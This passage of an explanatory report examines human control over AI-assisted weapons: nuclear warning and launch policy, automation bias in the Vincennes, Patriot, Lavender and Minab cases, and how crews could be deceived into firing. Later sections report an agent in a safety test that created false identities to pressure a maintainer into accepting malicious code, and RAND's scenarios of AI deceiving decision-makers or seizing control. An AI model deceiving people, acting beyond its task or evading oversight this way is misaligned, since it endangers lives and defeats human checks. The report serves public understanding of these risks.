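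The Senate committee's text would go further than existing US law because it contains a ban. Members of both parties had proposed one in 2023. However, the Arms Control Association points out that the text would not stop the armed forces from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists a programme for reporting AI incidents among the House bill's technology provisions, but no nuclear ban.

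The UN resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The opponents included five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and North Korea) and Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. A state may vote against the resolution because of its other wording or because it doesn't want the Assembly to set rules for its arsenal, even if it doesn't want machines to launch missiles. The United States, Britain and France had all promised in 2022 to keep people in control of launch decisions.

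India told a UN meeting in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine of those states stayed away from the conference. The parties had already given up nuclear weapons, so their declaration put pressure on the nuclear-armed states but did not bind them.

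The Non-Proliferation Treaty might have been a more promising forum because its members include the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Its 2026 review conference ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

### Whether AI could mislead the person who decides

Most of these promises concern the decision to launch. Critics object that a president could make that decision personally and still start a war because an AI system had misread the data. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) outlines six hypothetical ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely, without suggesting that software would need to launch the weapons itself.

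AI could also improve warnings. A program that compared data from all the sensors might have recognised within seconds that the 1979 warning came from exercise data. If software saved two minutes of analysis, a president with eight minutes to decide would have ten. General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM, said in 2024 that AI should help commanders handle large amounts of data but never make the decision for them.

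How far to trust an improved system depends on how rare real attacks are. Suppose a system always detects a real attack but gives one serious false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a surprise attack is one in 1,000 per year. The chance that a given alarm is real is then about

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%.

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 9%, and about ten of every eleven alarms would still be false. Leaders told that the new system was ten times as reliable might easily give its warnings more weight than a 9% chance justifies.

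If a crisis raised the chance of an attack in a particular week to 5%, an alarm from the original system that week would have about a 96% chance of being real, and Petrov's scepticism would be a poor guide. This calculation assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis. They could well be, because both sides move forces, interfere with each other's sensors and launch conventional missiles that may look like nuclear ones. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a program on, so they have to rely on simulations and missile tests.

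To guard against a single faulty sensor, US warning centres compare data from infrared satellites and ground radars, which work on different physical principles. If the two sources disagree, officers have good reason to doubt the alarm. But the radars may not detect the missiles until about ten minutes after launch, and the president could decide how to respond before then.

AI could weaken this safeguard even if both sensors stayed the same. If one program interpreted the data from both, an error in it could make the satellites and radars appear to agree. The president and the advisers would then see two confirmations that both came from the same error. In 1979 the officers avoided a similar mistake because they could check the sensors directly. How readily people would question a program with a good record depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without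 enough checking.

Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that speakers at a forum on banning nuclear weapons warned that AI could leave decision-makers less time to defuse a crisis. Faster analysis could give a president more time to decide, but that extra time disappears if a rival's forces also react faster or if commanders expect an answer as soon as the software finishes.

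The president can also wait, because American submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and could retaliate after the first warheads had landed. Some analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service doubt that any president would treat an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Others want to remove the option of a quick launch so that the president would have to wait for better information. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, is a study Congress ordered in 2018 of ways to give the president more time. More time would help against any false alarm, including one caused by AI.

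The objection is therefore sound, although it doesn't show that AI would make warnings worse overall. A ban on AI launch decisions would do little to reduce the danger. The 2022 American policy comes closer to addressing it because it covers actions critical to informing the president, but it doesn't specify how much a person must check. For a missile like the Minuteman, an assessor should find out whether warning officers can examine the satellite and radar data without going through the same software, and whether they have time to do so before the president has to decide.

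## Judging whether human approval is more than a formality

An officer who approves every target without looking at it would satisfy most written rules on human approval but would never stop a wrong attack. To stop one, the officer needs enough time to check the target and information that doesn't come from the machine that recommended it. The officer also needs the skill to recognise when the machine may be wrong, and the freedom to refuse.

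### Time, information, skill and freedom

Suppose a program that selects targets sends an officer 30 recommendations in ten minutes. For each one, the officer has

10 × 60 / 30 = 20 seconds.

An officer with ten minutes to review 30 approval requests has 20 seconds for each. That is long enough to read a description and glance at an image, but not to phone an analyst or find a newer photograph. If a proper check takes two minutes, one officer would need an hour for all 30, and finishing in ten minutes would take six officers.

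Suppose also that the program gives each target a confidence score of 94%, and that the score is accurate. On average, 1.8 of the 30 recommendations would be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.94³⁰ ≈ 84%.

An officer who approves all 30 will therefore probably approve at least one wrong attack, even though each recommendation looks reliable.

More time helps only if the officer has information beyond what the program used. If the screen shows only the same database entry, the officer could study it for an hour and still make the same mistake. A howitzer crew can't see the target, so they can't tell whether the coordinates belong to a tank or a school bus. The forward observer can see it, so an assessor should concentrate on the observer's judgement.

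An officer's freedom to refuse depends partly on whether refusing would harm their career, and partly on what happens if they do nothing. A late answer prevents the attack when a human is in the loop, but lets it go ahead when a human is on the loop. Refusing can also be dangerous, because a ship's crew that holds fire against a real missile may die. Commanders of air defences therefore can't simply tell their crews to refuse whenever in doubt.

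### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but the captain decided to fire and turned the firing key himself. Aegis recorded its radar data and the buttons its operators pressed. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these recordings with the crew's testimony.

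| Minutes after take-off (approximate) | What the crew did or believed | What the aircraft was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The radar detected an aircraft 47 nautical miles (87 km) away | Leaving Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both military and civilian traffic |
| 2–3 | The ship began radio warnings, and an operator identified an Iranian F-14 fighter | Climbing normally and sending a civilian identification code |
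| 4 | The captain told his superior that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away | Continuing towards Dubai inside its air corridor |
| 5 | The captain held his fire at 20 nautical miles (37 km) | Climbing through 10,000 feet |
| 6 | An operator reported that the aircraft was descending, and the captain decided to fire | Still climbing |
| 7 | Two missiles hit the aircraft about 8 nautical miles (15 km) from the ship | At 13,500 feet |

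Aegis tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The mistaken identification probably came from separate equipment that sends aircraft a signal and receives a coded reply. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen but hadn't moved the equipment's search area by hand, so it stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The equipment could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

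The report of a descent was harder to explain, since the operator's display would have shown the altitude rising. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of one explanation unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The captain's air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on his console, but he trusted the operator and passed the report on. The large screens the captain used couldn't show altitude in real time.

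The captain learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, but General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had made it tilt. The captain had some freedom to refuse, and did refuse when his adviser wanted to fire at 20 nautical miles, but nobody had checked the reports he was given against the data.

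A second approval didn't help either. The captain's superior told him to warn the aircraft first, then agreed to the attack, but had no usable live data link and couldn't check the ship's account.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, hadn't answered the warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. The recordings are strong evidence of what the machine measured, but the inquiry is weaker evidence of who was to blame, because the US military was investigating itself and didn't have the airliner's flight recorder.

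The crew of the Vincennes would have done better to trust the computer over each other's reports of the aircraft's altitude, although the incident is sometimes given as an example of people trusting a computer too much.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In the Patriot cases, the computer itself was wrong. The loss of the British Tornado, on the night of 22–23 March 2003, was the first of three incidents during the invasion of Iraq. Two days later, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*, another battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. About a week after that, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

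The Tornado was descending quickly on its way back from a mission. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that would have been homing in on the battery's own radar. The equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly received no valid reply. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the soldiers had about 60 seconds to decide, and they fired. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the soldiers had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

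The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole war. It found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone" because it received so little information from other units. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board cautioned that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

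Patriot's designers built it for heavy missile attacks, in which most fast objects on the radar would be missiles. In Iraq, batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would give about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An operator who had learned to trust the software in exercises full of missiles would have trusted it far too much in Iraq.

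But the same batteries successfully engaged at least eight, and probably all, of the nine missiles, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Crews who doubted every warning might have saved the Tornado but let a missile through. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington research centre, that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

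### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers can test for automation bias by comparing people who receive different advice on the same task. They can't tell from accidents how common the bias is, because investigators rarely study the many times operators correctly trusted or corrected a machine.

The largest such experiment on a military task described here is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, led the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Some read descriptions that presented the adviser as highly competent, and others didn't. Horowitz and Kahn registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient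 results afterwards.

They found that reliance on AI did not simply rise or fall with experience:

| Background in AI | Typical reaction to its advice |
|---|---|
| Least | Slightly too sceptical, a tendency called algorithm aversion |
| Limited | Too trusting |
| Most | The excess trust levelled off |

Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected the results. The finding about limited experience is a warning for armies that plan to give officers a short introduction to AI, which may increase their confidence more than it improves their judgement. But the survey compared different people at one time and didn't measure how training changed anyone.

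Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of civilians on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and the public has no obvious reason to approach such a task differently. This is a reasonable defence for studying a basic human tendency, but much less convincing for predicting what a Patriot crew would do. Soldiers have practised with their equipment, work in teams and may die if they are wrong. Training could make them better at spotting the machine's errors or, as with Patriot in 2003, teach them to trust it. The survey therefore supports the claim that automation bias is widespread and depends on experience, but it doesn't show how often trained operators would approve a wrong target.

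Advice from a language model may also affect an officer differently than a simple label such as "hostile". A model can write a fluent explanation of why a target is lawful, and an officer in a hurry may treat the explanation as evidence. Researchers could measure this by giving trained officers the same mix of right and wrong recommendations, showing half of them a written justification as well, and comparing how many wrong targets each group approves.

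### Lavender

The best-known allegation of careless approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the military had relied heavily on Lavender's lists of suspected militants and given officers very little time to check them. The Cove, an Australian Army professional discussion site, reviews the dispute. The contested figures include a list of 37,000 people, an error rate of 10% and an approval time of about 20 seconds per target.

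If all three figures were right, the list would have wrongly included about 3,700 people, and one officer could have gone through all of it in 26 eight-hour shifts.

The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and that the reported figures were "baseless in fact". It also said the reporting misunderstood its directives and international law.

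Both sides agree that Lavender exists and is used to cross-reference intelligence, but the claims about the speed and quality of the approvals remain allegations. The six officers could describe what they saw without knowing how the whole military used the system. The military's reply doesn't settle the question either, because officers could approve a target in 20 seconds even if the tool was designed to help them analyse it. Records of how long each review took, what else the officer consulted and how often officers rejected a target would be much better evidence than either side's general description.

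### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

Similar questions arose about the American campaign against Iran in 2026. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

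O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month. The first figure averages one target every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long people spent on each approval, because many worked in parallel and planners had prepared some targets years earlier. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

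The strike on the wrongly labelled primary school in Minab, southern Iran, came on the first morning of the war. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. UN and Iranian officials report at least 168.

The Minab school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report. People reviewed the building several times without updating the database. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry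 also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

Much of the public account comes from anonymous officials because the Pentagon had not formally released the inquiry's findings by July (Associated Press, 2026).

| Question | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Did an American missile hit the school? | The Associated Press says at least one did. By June, the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the nearby base, according to Airwars |
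| Was the target record out of date? | Several news organisations report this from people familiar with the inquiry |
| Did AI choose the school? | Public reporting doesn't establish this |
| Did anyone check the intelligence shortly before the strike? | Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used an optional process for vetting the underlying intelligence |
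| Did a person make the final decision? | Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, says people always do, but this doesn't show what they checked at Minab |

Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that the US had compiled over decades. If so, AI would not have been needed to choose the school. A human error would have come first, and faster targeting would have given people less chance to notice it.

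Whatever role AI played, the officers who reviewed the strike needed an independent source of information. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth had cut by 90% the teams that help commanders confirm that targets are military and list protected places such as schools. Catching such errors was part of the missing staff's job, though they might not have caught this one.

### When automation reduces error

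Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the mistake at Minab. Software could have compared old and new satellite photographs and detected the new walls and the separate entrance, and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. A program can also compare every image without getting tired, unlike a person who has to check hundreds of sites.

The Vincennes case supports the same argument. An automatic message that the aircraft was climbing might have corrected the false report before the captain fired, and the computer wouldn't have had to decide what the aircraft was or whether to attack it.

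Human analysts are sometimes more accurate than software, however. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software may have improved since then, and an average for all objects is only weak evidence of how well it could spot a new wall around a known building.

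The effect of an error also depends on the software's job. When a program that looks for reasons to stop an attack raises a false objection, a person has to check again, whereas a false identification by a program that proposes targets may lead to an attack on the wrong people. Armies can therefore benefit from automatic checks before they have software reliable enough to select targets. But officers may come to treat the absence of an objection as proof that a target is lawful.

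### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy is to slow the process down. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units", meaning batteries operating cut off from other units, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. These recommendations came from investigations of real failures, but they aren't experimental evidence that slower operation works. Delay could be fatal during a missile attack, but taking another hour to check before striking a building that has stood in the same place for years is usually much less risky.

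The three cases offer stronger support for a second source of information. On the Vincennes the correct altitude was on a console that nobody checked, the Patriot batteries had poor links to other units, and in the Minab case the analyst's note was in the wrong system. A second person is a weaker remedy because that person also needs different evidence, as the Vincennes captain's superior did. The Cove's article proposes that another officer approve high-risk strikes recommended by AI, and that a military lawyer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". The lawyer's question directly addresses the need for a second source, but the article gives no trial results for either proposal.

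Better displays make a second source easier to use. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on Aegis's large screens, and studying how to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft automatically. Both changes address specific causes of confusion on the Vincennes without relying on a frightened crew to remember another step.

Training can help if it includes the machine's mistakes. Fogarty suggested flying some target drones like airliners during live missile exercises, so that crews would practise holding their fire. An army could similarly plant known errors among the recommendations of target-selection software and count how many the officers catch. Such tests would also show whether a training course reduces automation bias or only makes officers more confident.

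Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software could supply the missing second source if it draws on newer images and public records, but if it reads the same outdated database, it will only confirm the error more quickly.

Assessors could use records of refusals to check any of these remedies. With the 94% confidence score from the earlier example, there is a 16% chance that 30 targets in a row are all correct, so an officer who approves all 30 may have made no mistakes. For 100 targets the chance is about 0.2%, so an officer who approves them all has almost certainly approved a wrong one. Refusals alone don't prove care, because an officer could reject targets at random. An assessor would also need to see the reasons for each refusal, the time spent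 on each target, and the results of tests with planted errors.

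## Judging whether people could be deceived into acting

A howitzer that no computer can load or aim will still fire if its crew believe a false order. Unauthorised software could therefore use such a weapon through social engineering, the security term for deceiving or manipulating people into acting instead of attacking a machine. This differs from the honest mistakes of the Vincennes and Patriot crews because a person or program deliberately misleads the crew.

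Deceiving one person usually isn't enough to cause an attack, but the people involved don't all have the same chance of noticing the deception. If a false report misled the officer who approves a howitzer's attack, the gun crew, who can't see the target, would receive a genuine order and have no reason to doubt it. An assessor should therefore count only the people who judge an order on their own evidence, who may be far fewer than those who carry it out.

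### Safeguards against false orders

Conventional forces also authenticate orders, though with fewer barriers than nuclear forces. Many military radios encrypt transmissions with secret keys, and a radio without the current key can't communicate with them. A soldier who hears an unfamiliar voice can also issue a challenge that only someone with the current codes can answer. US artillery units normally do this when an observer first requests fire. These protections work only while the keys and codes stay secret, so units change them regularly.

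As with nuclear orders, authentication doesn't show whether an order makes sense. If someone deliberately misleads an observer, the observer's request will still be properly authenticated.

Closed channels are radios and networks that only approved users can reach. An AI system on the internet may be able to message a soldier's personal phone, but it can't speak on a gun battery's radio network unless it first gets into military equipment. Closed channels help only if people stay on them. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed planned air strikes in Yemen in a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. The pilots didn't receive their orders through that group, but people used to discussing attacks on an ordinary app may be less suspicious of a false message there.

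Soldiers can also confirm an unusual order by a second route, such as by contacting the sender on a different system. This works well against forgery, because an impostor would have to control both routes, but not when a false report has misled the real commander, who will sincerely confirm the order. Confirmation also takes time. Planners can take an hour to confirm an attack on a warehouse, but a Patriot crew with 60 seconds to respond may not be able to call anyone.

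The last safeguard is the duty to refuse unlawful orders. American soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders, and many other armed forces have similar rules. But soldiers normally presume that an order is lawful, so the duty protects best against obviously illegal orders, such as an order to fire on a hospital. A false order could look ordinary. For example, a howitzer crew given the coordinates of a hospital, described as an ammunition store, would have no reason to refuse.

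### Why several people may accept the same false order

Suppose that three people must agree before a weapon fires, and that each would accept a false order one time in ten. If they judge independently, the chance that all three accept it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 cases.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases all three rely on the same false picture, such as a map that shows enemy vehicles where there are none. In those cases each accepts the order 80% of the time. In the other 95% they judge independently, as before. The chance that all three accept the order becomes

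0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.027, or 2.7%.

The chance that all three people accept a false order is now about 27 times as high. Part of the increase comes from each person accepting a false order 13.5% of the time instead of 10%. But three independent people with that error rate would all accept it in only about 0.25% of cases, so most of the increase comes from people making the same mistake together.

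| Who has to agree | Chance that everyone accepts the false order |
|---|---|
| Three people who always judge independently | 0.1% |
| Three people who share a false picture in 5% of cases | 2.7% |
| Four people who share a false picture in 5% of cases | 2.1% |
| Ten people who share a false picture in 5% of cases | 0.5% |
| Three people, one of whom always has separate evidence | 0.4% |

Giving one of the three people a separate source of information helps slightly more than adding seven people who look at the same map. The percentages are invented, since nobody has published the rate at which soldiers accept false orders, and different assumptions would change how large the differences are. Separate evidence helps for the same reason that separate safety features help in a fuze.

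Repeated attempts make deception more likely to succeed. At 2.7% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is about 50% if nobody raises the alarm. Refusing a false order is much more useful when the person also reports it, because the warning can stop further attempts.

The five example weapons differ in how much their crews can check for themselves.

| Weapon | Whose cooperation an attack needs | What they can check besides the order |
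|---|---|---|
| Towed howitzer | The approving officer, the fire direction centre and the gun crew | An observer can usually see the target, but the crew can't |
| Crewed fighter | The pilot, and the ground crew if the jet isn't armed yet | The pilot may see the target area and can question a controller |
| Patriot battery | The operators, or nobody further once they have chosen automatic mode | Radar tracks, identification replies and reports from other units |
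| Small strike drone | The people who prepare and launch it, and the operator | Live video from the drone |
| Land-based nuclear missile | At least two crews of two officers | The order's codes, but not the reasons for it |

The Minuteman requires the most people to agree at the moment of launch, but all four officers would act on the same order. A drone operator may work almost alone but can see the target, if the video is genuine.

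### An experiment on soldiers' social media

No public experiment seems to have tested whether software could deceive a crew into firing a weapon. The nearest evidence about soldiers comes from an allied country's military exercise. *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019) describes how researchers from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia joined the team playing the enemy. After three to four weeks of preparation, the researchers used public data and social media to find out about the troops and influence them.

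The researchers identified every member of certain units, found the exact locations of several battalions and learned about troop movements. Every soldier they approached directly gave them a phone number, an email address and pictures of equipment. They also wanted to see whether they could get soldiers to leave their positions or neglect their duties. They report that they did "instil undesirable behaviour", but they kept the details secret for security reasons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outsiders can influence soldiers through their phones, but it does not show how many soldiers would respond.

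The armed forces noticed some of the deception, reported several fake pages and profiles, and once circulated a warning. Facebook removed pages that imitated the armed forces' official page within two hours, but it never suspended one of the four profiles that impersonated real people.

A soldier who abandons a launcher makes it less likely to fire, so this result is very different from getting a unit to fire one. The researchers reached individuals on personal accounts, where people don't expect messages to be authenticated. To make a unit fire, they would have needed several soldiers to act together on an order from outside the usual channel. In a related publication, NATO StratCom COE warned that the same methods could undermine decisions at a strategic level. That concern is reasonable because senior officials can also be reached on their phones, but the experiment did not test it.

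### Impersonations of senior officials

Several people have since impersonated officials with AI-generated voices or video. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin found the caller's questions suspicious and ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was an impostor. In mid-2025 somebody used an AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, but American officials said these attempts failed.

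A convincing face or voice is therefore no longer good evidence of identity. But both impostors used ordinary commercial services, and neither is known to have tried to start an attack. Someone posing as a general on a video call would still have to persuade an officer to skip authentication and issue an order through the military's own system. The officer could refuse by following the normal procedure. The risk is greater for decisions that leaders make in informal conversations, before anyone writes a formal order.

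### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency (2018) blamed human error the same day and said nobody had hacked its system.

A supervisor began an unannounced drill at 8:05 a.m., during a shift change. MPR News (2018) reported that the drill message wrongly included the words "This is not a drill". One employee mistook the drill for a real attack and sent the public alert two minutes later. The employee's main error was failing to hear or understand that the exercise was a test, according to the federal inquiry's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Hawaii's inquiry also blamed poor software design and weak management controls, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports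 on False Alert*.

Other officers who heard the same message recognised it as a drill. If the system had required one of them to agree, the alert would probably never have gone out. State officials could also check separately with the US military, and they confirmed that no missile was coming, but only about three minutes after the alert, when it was already on people's phones.

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency announced on social media at 8:20 that the alert was false, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The FCC, the American communications regulator, reported that it took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system itself. The agency then began work on additional technical safeguards.

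The employee was trained and had the job of handling such warnings, yet acted on a false message within two minutes. The case differs from a missile launch because nobody set out to deceive the employee, who needed no one else's approval, and the alert only told people to take shelter. But a deliberate deception could plausibly have the same effect on someone in a similar position, and a missile crew could not send a correction after launch.

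### Experiments on AI persuasion

An AI system that wanted people's help might try to persuade them openly instead of forging an order. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute supported the research.

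In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI system or a person who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The human persuaders included international debating champions, whom the researchers paid to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

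The AI systems shifted opinions more than every group of humans did, beating ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written, but their results did not improve significantly.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to similar lengths and delays, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were true. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied.

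The fourth experiment measured what people did as well as what they thought. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, a chat with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and a chat with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from about 13 points to 2. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers found no remaining effect on donations. But a crew has to obey a firing order only once, so this fading offers little protection.

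But giving away part of £1 in a survey is very different from firing a missile. A shift of 13 points in an average rating also doesn't mean that 13% of people would do something they had opposed. The participants were talking to strangers and had no rules to follow or colleagues to consult. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that authentication can stop a persuasive AI from reaching people.

Firing orders are also short and follow a fixed format. An AI imitating one couldn't overwhelm the crew with facts, so it would probably lose most of the advantage it had in these experiments. The results apply more directly to an officer who discusses targets at length with an AI adviser. Such an adviser would already be on the closed network and wouldn't need to impersonate anyone. It could produce long arguments quickly, and the officer might not notice if parts of them were false.

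### The agent that pressured a software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, tried to deceive a real person although nobody had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve cybersecurity challenges. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs.

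In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

The false identities made one agent look like several supporters, so a maintainer who counted them would have seen agreement. The code was separate evidence that people could examine without trusting anyone who recommended it.

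Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. This implies Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to other settings. In some runs AISI had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed by permitted means. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

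Most of the public evidence comes from AISI's investigation of its own test. The institute declined interview requests from Scientific American, but it plans to have METR, which evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review.

AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". In *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, Mitchell (2026) reports that security specialists warned against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. One refusal is encouraging, but it can't show how often maintainers would refuse.

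Open-source maintainers routinely consider proposals from strangers, but gun crews do not take requests from the public. The incident therefore differs from deceiving a crew into firing. It is much more like the risk of altered software reaching a weapon through an update, because many weapons use open-source code. An agent might tamper with a weapon this way by deceiving a maintainer, without needing to deceive a soldier.

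### RAND's study of human extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, considers three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could give AI a role in the decision, an AI system could deceive the people who decide, or it could take control without permission when safeguards were weak. The AI might deceive people with political messages that made a strike seem necessary, or with false technical data.

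RAND's researchers "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons, but they could not rule out extinction from engineered diseases. They listed four things an AI system would need in any of their scenarios: the aim of causing extinction, access to key machines, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. RAND therefore treats the need for human help as a serious obstacle that an AI system could in principle overcome by deception.

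RAND's finding on nuclear weapons is easy to misread because it concerns extinction. A president who ordered a strike after a false warning could kill millions of people without endangering the species. The finding therefore doesn't rule out a successful deception, and it gives little reassurance to someone assessing the risk from a single missile.

Michael Vermeer, one of the report's researchers, defended its argument in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such dangers, disagreed, arguing that an AI system that had gained control of society could order part of the population to kill the rest, or get a few people to make weapons by giving them a false reason. It pointed out that past genocides required no advanced technology.

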